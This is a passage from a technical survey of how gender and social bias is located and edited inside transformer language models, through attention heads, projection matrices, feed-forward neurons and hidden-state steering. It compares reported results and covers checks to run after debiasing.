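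The method had selected the heads using SEAT, so the researchers also measured bias using the probabilities of "he" and "she", with between 10 and 45 heads masked. The association of women with arts and men with mathematics fell from 1.23 to 0.71 with 15 or 20 heads masked, then rose to 0.99 with all 45. The association of women with family and men with careers was 1.39 before masking, never fell below 1.23, and reached 1.57 with all 45 masked. The best number of heads to mask therefore depends on the stereotype. The researchers did not apply this second measure to the three-head edit.

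Another check compared attention weights before and after a gender swap. The researchers swapped "women" and "men" in 500 sentences that linked a gender with a stereotyped trait, such as "women are emotional". In the heads with positive scores, attention from the trait word to the gender word was significantly higher in the original sentences than in the swapped ones. The other heads showed no significant difference. In one head, the attention from "emotional" was 0.0167 to "women" and 0.0073 to "men".

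Debiasing a whole model can also change what individual heads do. The researchers found fewer biased heads in four debiased versions of BERT than in the originals, but in three versions some heads that had opposed the bias now increased it. Leteno and colleagues' head ablations showed that fine-tuning can also change which heads matter.

A more recent method, from Han et al. (2026), masks heads that are active when a model answers directly but mostly inactive when it reasons step by step. This reduced measured unfairness by 49.4% for direct answers and 40.3% with reasoning. *Attention Pruning* (2026) also switches off heads in trained models, and selects them using simulated annealing, a search method that can test combinations of heads. Searching combinations makes sense because the effects of masking individual heads aren't additive, as the results for 3 and 45 heads show.

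### Removing part of a head's output with ROBIN

A head that carries a stereotype may also help the model with grammar, so ROBIN, the method in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026), removes only a few directions from the output of each selected head. It uses 1,584 pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ only in the gender of their pronouns.

ROBIN ranks heads by how sensitive the model's pronoun prediction is to each head's attention weights. It measures this sensitivity for both sentences in every pair, then combines the average with the average square, which gives more weight to heads with high sensitivity on a few pairs. The score has no sign and does not compare "he" with "she", so a head that helps predict pronouns from grammar can rank as high as one that carries a stereotype.

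For each of the top 20 heads, Jahan takes up to 400 pairs and subtracts the head's output at the pronoun in one sentence from its output in the other. A singular value decomposition then finds the four directions that account for most of these differences. If the rows of $V$ are these directions, the edited output is

$$x' = x - V^{\top} V x$$

For example, removing the single direction (1, 0) from a head's output of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), whereas masking the head would give (0, 0). In BERT, ROBIN removes 4 of the 64 dimensions in each selected head.

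Jahan measures bias as the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities of the two pronouns. The table compares ROBIN with masking 20 whole heads, which Jahan selected by average sensitivity alone. Perplexity values are comparable only within a row, because encoders and decoders need different versions of the measure.

| Model | Gap: original | Gap: heads masked | Gap: ROBIN | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: heads masked | Perplexity: ROBIN |
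|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |

ROBIN damaged language modelling much less than masking did. It raised perplexity by at most 7.2%, while masking more than doubled DistilGPT-2's perplexity. The two methods shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads in every model, so ROBIN's advantage probably comes from how it edits the heads. The edit increased running time by 7% to 11%. Editing only 8 or 10 heads produced much of the reduction in the gap.

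It is less clear that ROBIN removes a stereotype. Jahan used the same WinoBias data to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result, and acknowledges that the edit may be specialised to those sentences. On StereoSet, the edit moved the share of stereotyped choices 0.8 to 1.5 points further from the neutral value of 50 in BERT, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. Jahan found no consistent pattern across models and kinds of stereotype, and makes no claim based on this test.

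The directions come from comparing a sentence that contains "he" with one that contains "she", so they describe stated gender whether or not the model associates nurses with women. Removing them could make the model worse at using stated gender, and general perplexity may not show this damage.

The gap, like Cai and colleagues' measure, also changes when both pronouns become more or less likely by the same factor, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a weaker preference for one pronoun.

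ROBIN's edit also depends on the arbitrary coordinates of a head's output. Suppose the direction to remove is (1, 1) and the head's output is (2, 0). The edited output is then (1, −1). If an engineer doubles the second coordinate of the head's output for every input and halves the matching row of the output projection, the unedited model behaves as before. But the direction is now (1, 2), and the same procedure gives (1.6, −0.8), or (1.6, −0.4) in the old coordinates. Finding and removing the directions after the output projection would avoid this problem. The head scores in *Bias A-head?* don't have this problem, because multiplying a head's whole output by $m_h$ has the same effect in any coordinates.

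### Editing the projection matrices

Editing the weights of a projection matrix is permanent and adds no computation when the model runs. To find which weights to change, Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues trained two versions of BERT-base with opposite biases and compared them (*Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, 2024).

Both training sets were built from Wikipedia sentences with exactly one gender word and one stereotyped word, such as "nurse" or "engineer". In the stereotypical set, the gender word was changed wherever it didn't fit the stereotype, and in the anti-stereotypical set, wherever it did. The sets were otherwise identical, and both included an equal number of neutral sentences. On WEAT, a word association test similar to SEAT, the two models scored 0.93 and −0.75, where positive values indicate a stereotype. On StereoSet, their scores differed only slightly, 61.0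 against 58.9, because that test covers many associations that the training had not changed.

Lutz and colleagues then pruned both models. They repeatedly fine-tuned each one, removed the 10% of weights closest to zero, and reset the remaining weights to their starting values. Models pruned by up to 40% still performed well and largely kept their biases. At every level of pruning, fewer than 0.5% of the weights survived in one model but not the other. These weights were mostly in the last layers, especially in the attention output matrix, $W_O$. The surviving weights whose values differed most between the models were in the same places.

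To test whether the selected weights matter, Lutz and colleagues moved them towards or beyond their values in the other model:

$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{target}} + c\,(\theta_{\text{reference}} - \theta_{\text{target}})$$

With $c = 1$, the target model takes on the reference model's values for the selected weights. With $c = 2$, the change is twice as large, which removed the measured bias on WEAT. In models pruned by 30%, this raised perplexity by only 0.04, from about 5.7. Editing the same number of randomly chosen weights had little or no effect on bias.

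Moving the selected weights away from a stereotypical reference model also removed the stereotype on WEAT in a BERT model trained on separate, neutral text. With an anti-stereotypical reference, the results were mixed.

Editing 0.5% of the weights can be enough to change the bias, but the other weights may also contain bias. When Lutz and colleagues instead selected weights by the size of their difference between the two models, the effect kept growing until they had edited 20% to 40% of the weights. Random edits are a weak comparison for this selection method because random weights differ less between the two models, so moving them towards the reference changes the model less. A better control would change other weights by the same total amount.

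Pruning whole attention heads revealed no difference between the two models. Lutz and colleagues suspect that heads are too coarse a unit for the biases they had introduced. Two models can depend on the same heads even when those heads add different associations to the residual connection, and a change inside $W_O$ is enough to cause this difference.

#### Why this need not contradict the high query and key scores

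Li and colleagues measured vectors in the original BERT and found the highest scores at the queries and keys. Lutz and colleagues instead compared the weights of two models after additional training, and found the largest differences in $W_O$. Both models started from the same BERT, so the comparison would not show any bias they inherited equally. The original model's stereotypes could therefore depend heavily on queries and keys even if the additional training changed mostly $W_O$.

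The 2021 detectors also took no measurement directly after the output projection, so $W_O$ could account for part of the rise in their scores between the averaged attention and the end of the layer. The pruning experiment could not have found differences in the embeddings, because Lutz and colleagues excluded the embedding layer from pruning.

Exchanging matrices between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical models would compare the sites more directly. A researcher could copy $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together, then $W_V$, then $W_O$, from one model to the other and measure how much each exchange changes the probabilities of "he" and "she" for a masked pronoun. This would show where additional training puts a new stereotype, but the query, key and value patches are still the appropriate test for stereotypes that BERT learned in its original training.

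## Debiasing in the feed-forward network, the hidden state or whole layers

An association can bypass attention, or a feed-forward network can add it after attention. To change such an association, an engineer has to modify the feed-forward network, adjust the hidden state or retrain whole layers.

### When the evidence points outside attention

A bias score that rises between the averaged attention and the layer output, as it did throughout BERT in Li and colleagues' measurements, is one sign that the feed-forward network adds bias. The residual connection alone can cause such a rise, so the evidence is stronger if the feed-forward term also increases the gender lean of "nurse", and stronger still if patching the feed-forward output changes the predicted pronoun. Cai and colleagues' causal tests on two decoders suggest that the feed-forward network contributes to bias in the lower layers.

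Another reason to look beyond attention heads is that editing those chosen for bias can work no better than editing random ones. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) tested the practice of finding "bias heads" and switching them off. In two models, no set of heads reduced the rate of unfair answers more than random heads from the same layers did. Switching off the complementary heads destroyed the models' refusals, so the test could detect an effect. One hypothesis was supported by a correlation of −0.950 but failed when tested by an intervention.

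### Training whole layers

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, fine-tune a model until the vectors of stereotyped words are orthogonal to those of gendered words, which means that their dot products are zero. For each gendered word $a$, such as "she" or "man", they average its vectors in layer $i$ over many sentences to get $v_i(a)$. If $E_i(t,x)$ is the vector of a stereotyped word $t$, such as "nurse", in sentence $x$, the debiasing loss is

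$$L_i = \sum_{t} \sum_{x} \sum_{a} \big(v_i(a) \cdot E_i(t,x)\big)^2$$

A second loss protects the model's information about gendered words. It sums the squared distances between the new and original vectors of every word, in every layer, for sentences that contain a gendered word. In the total loss, the debiasing loss has a weight of 0.2 and the protective loss has a weight of 0.8.

In the earlier example with vectors of two numbers, "nurse" is at (2, 3), "she" at (2, 1) and "he" at (−2, 1). The dot products of "nurse" with the pronouns are 7 and −1, and the debiasing loss is 50. Removing the gender component moves "nurse" to (0, 3), where both dot products are 3. The loss is still 18, although "nurse" is now equally similar to both pronouns. Training therefore also removes what "nurse" has in common with both pronouns, such as referring to a person. A loss on the squared difference between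 the two dot products would fall from 64 to 0 and would not penalise what the words have in common.

The loss can use vectors from the first layer, the last layer or all layers. It can apply to the stereotyped word only (token level) or to every word in its sentence (sentence level), which makes six versions. The choice of layer determines which vectors the loss uses, not which weights change, so a loss on the last layer's vectors also trains the layers below it.

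The table shows the token-level results for BERT on three gender tests from SEAT, where a negative score means a reversed association. The last column is an average over five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests.

| Layers in the loss | SEAT-6 | SEAT-7 | SEAT-8 | GLUE (five tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 1.04 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 75.8 |
| First | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 75.0 |
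| Last | 1.02 | −1.18 | 0.47 | 75.2 |
| All | 0.68 | −0.09 | 0.60 | 74.9 |
| All, with randomly chosen words | 1.16 | −0.08 | −0.29 | 75.9 |

Across five models, the all-layer, token-level version worked best, and Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that debiasing only selected layers is not enough. The evidence from BERT is weak. Training on a random split of the word lists left one significant association, while training on the real split left two. In a separate test, the model had to recognise that a sentence about an occupation neither implies nor contradicts the same sentence about a man or a woman. It did so confidently for 83.2% of pairs before debiasing, 89.3% after, and 87.0% after training with random words, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on choosing the right words. The study also compared only the first layer, the last layer and all layers, so it doesn't show whether a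 group of middle layers would do better.

The effect on performance varied greatly between models. The GLUE average fell from 80.6 to 68.7 in RoBERTa and from 79.2 to 67.5 in ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT. Fine-tuning with random words lowered performance at least as much, so the cause was probably the fine-tuning itself rather than the loss of gender information.

### Letting a profile choose the layers

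Joniak and Aizawa (2022), in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, used pruning to look for a better set of layers in BERT-base. They divided the attention matrices into blocks and gave each block a trainable score $S$. A block stays active only if its score passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$W' = W \odot \mathbf{1}\big[\sigma(S) > \tau\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. They froze BERT's weights and trained only the scores, using Kaneko and Bollegala's objective. If removing a block improves the objective, they suspect that the block contributed to the bias.

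With square blocks, the first and last layers generally kept more of their weights than the others. With head-sized blocks, pruning removed between 58 and 93 of the 144 heads, mostly in the intermediate layers. Joniak and Aizawa therefore selected layers 1 to 4, counting from 0, and left out layer 5 because it had the most surviving heads. They then applied the debiasing objective to the selected layers of the unpruned model.

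| Layers in the loss | Level | Stereotype score (50 is neutral) | SEAT-6 | SEAT-7 | SEAT-8 | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | | 62.8 | 1.04 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 79.3 |
| All | Sentence | 56.9 | 0.98 | −0.34 | −0.29 | 75.2 |
| Last | Sentence | 61.6 | 0.39 | −0.89 | −0.11 | 78.7 |
| 1 to 4 | Token | 58.5 | 1.03 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 77.7 |
| 1 to 4 | Sentence | 53.5 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 74.7 |

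At sentence level, debiasing layers 1 to 4 brought the StereoSet score closest to neutral, from 62.8 to 53.5. It also lowered GLUE by 4.6 points, and results on two of the three association tests got worse. Compared with debiasing all layers, the StereoSet score was 3.4 points better and GLUE was half a point lower.

This gives some support for the choice, but Joniak and Aizawa did not try another group of four layers, such as 6 to 9, so it is unclear whether the layers picked out in the pruning profile are special or whether any four would work as well. They pruned only attention matrices, so the profile also provides no evidence about the feed-forward networks in those layers.

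A stereotype score near the neutral value of 50 can also come from a damaged model that no longer distinguishes sensible endings from unrelated ones. One of the pruned models scored 49.5, but its score on a grammar task had dropped from 58.6 to 2.7. To detect this kind of damage, StereoSet includes a language modelling score, which is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful ending to an unrelated one.

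### Finding neurons that widen a gap

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, edit single neurons, which here means the 3,072 hidden units in each feed-forward network of BERT-base. They ask the model to complete sentences such as "The gender of this lonely person is ___" and measure the gap $G$ between the probabilities of "female" and "male", ignoring its sign. They score a neuron with activation $w$ by applying integrated gradients, the method that Kobayashi and colleagues used for feed-forward networks, to the gap:

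$$\mathrm{IG}^2 = w \int_0^1 G'(\alpha w)\, d\alpha = G(w) - G(0)$$

The second equality holds because only one neuron changes. The score is therefore how much the gap would shrink if only that neuron were set to zero. For example, if "female" has a probability of 0.5 and "male" 0.1, the gap is 0.4. If setting a neuron to zero changes these to 0.35 and 0.15, the gap falls to 0.2 and the neuron scores 0.2. A neuron that narrows the gap has a negative score, so the method leaves it active. The edit zeroes every neuron whose score is at least a fifth of the maximum score.

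In FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on text with altered group terms, silencing the selected neurons reduced the gender gap for negative adjectives by 23%. Doubling their activations widened it by 29%. Changing the same number of random neurons had little effect. In BERT, the edit changed an average of only about one neuron for gender and 15 for ethnicity.

On StereoSet, BERT's stereotype score fell from 56.9 to 52.8, while its language modelling score fell only from 87.3 to 86.6. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also silenced all neurons that helped predict either group. This gave a better stereotype score of 51.0, but the language modelling score fell to 31.5. In the same comparison, Kaneko and Bollegala's method worsened BERT's stereotype score, raising it to 62.4.

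The gap can still include a general preference for one gender as well as a stereotype. Comparing the gap across adjectives before selecting neurons would separate the two.

Most of the selected neurons were in the last three layers, with 56% of BERT's in the twelfth. FairBERTa had almost the same number of these neurons as RoBERTa, but 26% of them were in the first two layers, compared with 3% in RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues suggest that FairBERTa became less biased because these neurons moved away from the output, but they did not test this by moving neurons in a single model. They also examined the neurons at the masked word, where late layers have the most direct influence on the prediction.

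### Adding a side network with FAST

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, keep the original weights unchanged and add a small network beside one feed-forward network. Their method, FAST, chooses the layer with a form of activation patching. The model reads a prompt such as "Mom is more likely to", then the same prompt with "Dad". In a third run, it reads the "Dad" prompt with one layer's hidden states restored from the "Mom" run. For example, if the probability of "take care of the child" is 0.6 after "Mom" and 0.2 after "Dad", and restoring a layer raises the "Dad" probability to 0.5, that layer has an indirect effect of 0.3. FAST selects the layer with the largest average effect, which in BERT was the last one.

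The added network has 1,024 hidden units and takes the same input $h$ as the original:

$$\mathrm{FFN}'(h) = \mathrm{FFN}(h) + \mathrm{Act}(h K'^{\top})\, V'$$

where $\mathrm{Act}$ is a nonlinear function. Only $K'$ and $V'$ are trainable, about 1.6 million numbers in BERT. Training narrows the difference between the two groups' probabilities. Two further losses penalise changes to the model's other predictions for the same prompts and for simple ones such as "Mom is ___".

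In BERT, the gender stereotype score on StereoSet fell from 60.3 to 51.2, and the language modelling score rose from 84.2 to 86.3. The model also kept 96% of its answers on facts about social groups that should not change, such as which parent gives birth. Larger models kept fewer of these answers. In Llama-2-7B, the stereotype score fell from 66.3 to 55.7, but 21% of these answers changed.

Chen, Li and colleagues also tried the edit in every layer of BERT, a comparison missing from the pruning study. Editing the last layer gave the best result. Edits in layers 1 to 5 hardly reduced the bias, and edits in layers 6 to 10 reduced it but changed many more of the factual answers. So in this case the causal profile correctly indicated the best layer to edit.

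At the masked word, the last hidden state alone determines the prediction, so restoring it there recovers the biased answer wherever the bias came from. The restored hidden state also contains the output of attention. Recovering the biased answer this way therefore doesn't show that the last feed-forward network stores the bias. The paper acknowledges that it assumes, from earlier research, that feed-forward networks are responsible for the bias. Adding a network of the same size beside an attention block would test this assumption.

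### Silencing neurons without knowing their direction

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, silenced neurons in three newer decoders and found much less consistent results. These models have gated feed-forward networks. The researchers measured each neuron after the multiplication of its two projections, while the model read pairs of prompts such as "A man approached the officer on the street" and the same sentence with "woman". A neuron's score is the difference between its average activations for the two prompts, without the sign, averaged over all pairs:

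$$B = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left| \bar a_p^{(1)} - \bar a_p^{(2)} \right|$$

The final layer had the highest average score for all 30 combinations of model, language and social category. Before the multiplication, the peaks were often in the middle layers. Some of the concentration at the end could come from larger activations there, because the score uses raw differences and doesn't adjust for each layer's typical activation.

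The table shows the effect of silencing the neurons with the highest scores for religion. The bias scores come from BBQ, where a positive score means a tendency towards stereotyped answers. The text identifies the person asked about in clear questions but not in ambiguous ones.

| Model | Neurons silenced | Bias, ambiguous questions (%) | Bias, clear questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
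| | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

Silencing five neurons in the smaller model reduced bias on ambiguous questions but increased it on clear ones, and silencing 40 increased bias on both. In the larger model, silencing 20 neurons lowered the bias score on ambiguous questions by 4.5 points and reversed the bias on clear ones. The effects on written stories were also mixed. After the researchers silenced five neurons for race in the smaller model, a police officer in one story searched a Black man instead of threatening to shoot him, but the same edit added hostile neighbours to a story about a Latino family.

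Martra and colleagues attribute this to the score having no sign. If one neuron raises the probability of a stereotyped answer by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, both can have the same score. Silencing the first reduces bias, silencing the second increases it, and silencing both may leave it unchanged. Liu and colleagues' method distinguishes such neurons because it measures the effect on the output gap. The two studies also used different models and tests, so the sign may not explain the whole difference. Martra and colleagues did not silence random neurons for comparison, which makes the smaller changes hard to interpret.

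Across four edits, the smaller Llama model kept an average of 99.5% of its original performance on five tests of general ability. But each edit silenced at most 40 of 131,072 neurons, so this result reflects how small the edits were and isn't evidence that the model stores bias separately from its other abilities.

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses two scores, one for neurons that help a model infer a group from a stereotype and one for neurons that make its text differ between groups. It then fixes the selected activations at the projection layer, just before the model predicts a token.

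### Steering the hidden state with FairSteer

An engineer can edit a hidden state without knowing whether attention or a feed-forward network introduced the bias. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) edits hidden states while the model is running, and only when a detector finds bias.

The detector is a linear probe on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, trained to distinguish the model's stereotyped answers from its neutral ones. Its accuracy passed 90% in the middle layers of the tested models. To choose where to intervene, the researchers compared the probe's accuracy at each layer on 2,200 BBQ questions and picked the layer where it was highest, which was between layers 13 and 15 in all six models.

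The steering vector comes from 110 pairs of BBQ prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the stereotyped answer and the other with the neutral answer. The vector $v$ is the average hidden state for the neutral endings minus the average for the stereotyped ones. If the detector gives a probability $\hat y$ below 0.5 that the current hidden state $h$ is unbiased, FairSteer adds the vector:

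$$h' = \begin{cases} h + v & \text{if } \hat y < 0.5 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The answers in each pair are option letters, so the researcher needs to put the neutral answer under each letter equally often. Otherwise $v$ also contains a preference for a letter.

The table shows accuracy on BBQ without examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original | Vector always added | Vector added when the detector finds bias |
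|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% |

Adding the vector every time reduced Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B's bias on ambiguous questions but made the models less accurate, probably because the vector pushes them towards "unknown" even when the text gives the answer. The detector prevents much of this. It also kept the drop on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, to at most 0.4 points.

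These gains probably overstate how well the method works on new text. The detector's data included 58,492 BBQ examples, the same number as in the full test, and the researchers used four-fifths of their data for training. On CrowS-Pairs, which played no part in building the method, the stereotype score fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points. GPT-4's bias ratings of open-ended writing fell for all six models, by between 0.2 and 6.1 points on a 100-point scale.

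### Comparing attention and feed-forward edits

*I CAN Debias* (2026) cites interpretability research for the view that attention is a main site of social bias while feed-forward networks store facts. FAST is based on nearly the opposite assumption, that a stereotype is a kind of stored fact. Few studies have examined both components in the same models.

Hossain, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inclusive Language Models*, did so in five decoders with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared activations with a context influence score, which measures how far a passage changes the model's answer to a multiple-choice question:

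$$\mathrm{CI} = \sum_{o} p(o \mid \text{passage, question}) \log \frac{p(o \mid \text{passage, question})}{p(o \mid \text{question})}$$

They concluded that hidden states mainly carry information, that feed-forward networks pass on bias through a few strong activations, and that certain attention heads amplify it. They then scaled down the query, key and value matrices of the heads that correlated most with the score. In Llama-3.2-3B, this lowered the bias score on BBQ from 0.68 to 0.48, and fine-tuning on balanced examples lowered it further to 0.40. Fine-tuning alone lowered it to 0.54.

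The study supports editing attention, but it doesn't show that attention is the better site. Hossain and colleagues report that feed-forward edits made the models unstable, but they give no figures, and in an appendix they call feed-forward networks promising targets. The context influence score also counts every effect of the passage, including a correct change of answer when the passage identifies the person. A head that helps the model use evidence could therefore correlate with the score as strongly as a head that contributes to stereotyping. The study also combined same-numbered heads from different layers, a weakness it shares with Leteno and colleagues' experiment.

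A fair comparison would apply the same training objective to attention and to the feed-forward network, change the same number of weights in each, and include random edits of equal size. None of these studies made that comparison.

### Matching a profile to a site

The table lists candidate sites for a first intervention. Adiga and colleagues' ATLAS is included as the attention-based alternative.

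| Pattern in the measurements | Candidate site | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score rises after averaged attention, but the layer's input already had most of the lean | An earlier layer or the embedding | The split of the layer output into carried and added parts | Editing the current layer leaves the source in place |
| The feed-forward term raises the lean, and patching it changes the output | Selected feed-forward neurons | Liu and colleagues reduced bias with little loss in language modelling | Unsigned scores also select neurons that oppose the bias, as Martra and colleagues found |
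| Restoring one layer recovers most of the biased answer | A side network in that layer | Chen, Li and colleagues found the selected layer best among all layers of BERT | The test favours late layers, and the edit can change correct facts |
| Pruning or another profile points to a group of layers | A debiasing loss on those layers | Joniak and Aizawa moved the stereotype score from 62.8 to 53.5 | Other bias tests can get worse, and another group might work as well |
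| The association appears in most layers | A debiasing loss on all layers | Kaneko and Bollegala found this version best across five models | Large losses in accuracy in some models |
| A probe detects biased answers in the middle layers, and steering there improves the answers | The hidden state, with a detector | Li, Fan and colleagues raised accuracy on BBQ in six models | The detector may not work on other kinds of text |
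| The last token attends strongly to the favoured candidate, and patching those weights changes the answer | Attention weights | ATLAS brought the two candidates' probabilities closer together | The edit can also weaken a preference that the text justifies |

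## Measuring again after the intervention

An edit can lower the score that led the engineer to it and leave the model's predictions as biased as before. Four checks, in this order, catch most such failures:

1. Repeat the stagewise profile with the same sentences and controls, including the stages and layers that the edit didn't touch.
2. Measure bias in the output with a test that played no part in choosing or tuning the edit.
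3. Make an edit of the same kind and size at sites that the profile didn't select, and compare the results.
4. Measure what else the model lost.

The profile comes first because it takes little compute. If it shows no change at the intended stage, there is a problem with the edit or its code, and the other checks aren't needed yet.

### Repeating the profile

Debiasing can move a bias to a different component, so the second profile has to cover the whole network. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) applied Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis to GPT-2 small before and after debiasing it with two methods. Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model further on text with the gendered words swapped. The other method raises the dropout rate, the share of activations set to zero at random during training, to try to weaken associations between words.

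The total effect of replacing an occupation with "man" or "woman" fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with augmentation and to 1.86 with dropout. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were concentrated in the first two layers, counting the embedding as a layer, and changed most there. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that gender bias may originate in these layers. But Vig and colleagues had already found this concentration in the original GPT-2, and it may arise only because the test intervenes at the occupation word.

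The top three attention heads were in layer 0 of the original model, but in layers 1 and 5 after augmentation. In a sentence about a driver and a housekeeper, one of the heads in the new top three gave "keeper" about 0.5 of its attention when the sentence ended in "she" and about 0.2 when it ended in "he". An engineer who measured only layer 0 again would have missed this head.

Jeoung and Diesner also fine-tuned GPT-2 to detect toxic comments, which moved the leading heads to layer 10 and cut the total effect to 0.12. The smaller effect does not necessarily mean that the bias had gone. The total effect is also close to zero in a GPT-2 with random weights, and a model trained to label comments may have become worse at predicting pronouns.

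### Testing the output on new data

One bias test is not enough, because the same edit can improve the score on one test and worsen it on another. In Jeoung and Diesner's experiments, augmentation lowered GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score from 56.9 to 55.0, closer to the neutral value of 50, but raised one of its SEAT scores from −0.02 to 0.86.

The test also has to be new to the model. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three decoders on more than 12,000 examples drawn partly from WinoBias, CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BBQ, so none of those four could serve as an independent test. Instead, they had the models continue neutral prompts such as "My friend is a nurse", and scored each occupation as the share of continuations about women minus the share about men. For "electrician", fine-tuning moved Llama-3.1-8B's score from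 −0.90 to −0.17. The average spread between occupations fell from 0.28 to 0.08 when the model wrote reading exercises for learners of English, but did not fall when it wrote bedtime stories. At least one test should therefore resemble the system's actual use.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is a good example of how to keep data separate. The study steers hidden states to reduce six models' preference for Standard American English after text in African American English. It used 1,200 sentences to choose the layers, 7,000 sentence pairs to compute the steering direction, 1,000 pairs to set its strength and another 2,000 to measure the result.

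### When output bias falls but gender stays readable

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured both the output and the internal vectors of debiased encoders. They tested augmentation, dropout, ADELE (which trains small added modules on augmented text), and Kaneko and Bollegala's method, which they call orthogonal projection. In BERT-large, they compared applying augmentation and dropout during pre-training with applying them afterwards.

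The StereoSet column in the table combines neutrality with language modelling, and the DiFair column measures neutrality between genders. The best possible score on both is 100. The last column gives the compression from minimum description length probing, which is higher when gender is easier to read. A dash marks values that the paper shows only in a plot.

| Model | Debiasing | CrowS-Pairs (50 is neutral) | StereoSet | DiFair | Compression, last layer |
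|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | None | 58.02 | 62.02 | 63.91 | 23.47 |
| | Augmentation | 51.15 | 72.98 | 86.44 | – |
| | Dropout | 57.25 | 66.45 | 68.59 | 24.63 |
| | Orthogonal projection | 53.44 | 66.00 | 60.46 | – |
| | ADELE | 54.20 | 64.76 | 80.21 | – |
| BERT-large | None | 55.34 | 63.99 | 58.70 | 23.08 |
| | Augmentation in pre-training | 53.82 | 70.59 | 84.26 | 11.98 |
| | Augmentation afterwards | 56.87 | 69.14 | 84.56 | 20.34 |
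| | Dropout in pre-training | 46.56 | 54.95 | 91.09 | – |
| | Dropout afterwards | 57.63 | 67.45 | 64.03 | – |

Dropout improved BERT-base on all three output tests, yet gender became slightly easier to read from its last layer. Compression rose by only about 5%, which could be chance variation between training runs. The two augmented versions of BERT-large are stronger evidence that models with similar output scores can differ internally. Their StereoSet and DiFair scores are almost the same, but compression fell by nearly half in one and by an eighth in the other. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that only augmentation during pre-training clearly reduced the internal signal. They also state that every debiased model improved on at least two output tests, but by their figures RoBERTa with ADELE improved on only one.

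#### How both can happen

The output layer and a probe can use different parts of a vector. Suppose a vector has two numbers, and only the first affects the choice between "she" and "he". Before debiasing, texts about women have the vector (1, 0) and texts about men have (−1, 0). Afterwards, the vectors are (0.25, 2) and (−0.25, −2). The model's preference between the pronouns has shrunk to a quarter, but the distance between the two groups has roughly doubled, so a probe separates them more easily.

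The two tests also use different texts. Most biographies in Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's probing data indicate the person's gender with words such as "she", whereas a stereotype test leaves gender unstated. Compression can therefore rise simply because the model has become better at tracking stated gender.

#### When the internal trace matters

Further training can bring a hidden association back to the output. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained RoBERTa to recognise occupations from biographies. They measured the correlation between each occupation's share of women and its gap in accuracy between women and men. Discarding biographies so that each occupation had equal numbers of women and men in the training data cut this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but compression fell only from 4.12 to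 3.57. Retraining just the classification layer brought the correlation back to 0.70.

The second task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Augmentation lowered compression from 1.98 to 1.50 and narrowed the accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3. Retraining the last layer raised the gap only to 3.7. Of these two cases, debiasing was more durable in the one where compression fell by a larger proportion.

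A prompt can also bring the association back. When Bouchouchi and colleagues asked the fine-tuned Llama to describe people as in the 1950s, its spread between occupations rose to 0.39, close to the original 0.44. Removing the gender direction from every hidden state reduced the spread to 0.11. Because the prompt explicitly calls for old gender roles, the rise shows that the model still encodes the stereotypes, not that it applies them without such a prompt.

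Bias that remains in the hidden vectors matters most when a system uses those vectors directly. A search tool that matches CVs to jobs compares hidden vectors and doesn't use the output layer, so debiasing the model's predictions doesn't protect the tool's users. Internal associations can also differ from a model's answers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that models linked nurses and florists with women internally, yet some of them answered "male" when they had to choose a gender for an unclear image. If a model only produces text and will receive no more training, varied output tests should count for more than the probe.

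### Comparing with sites the profile did not select

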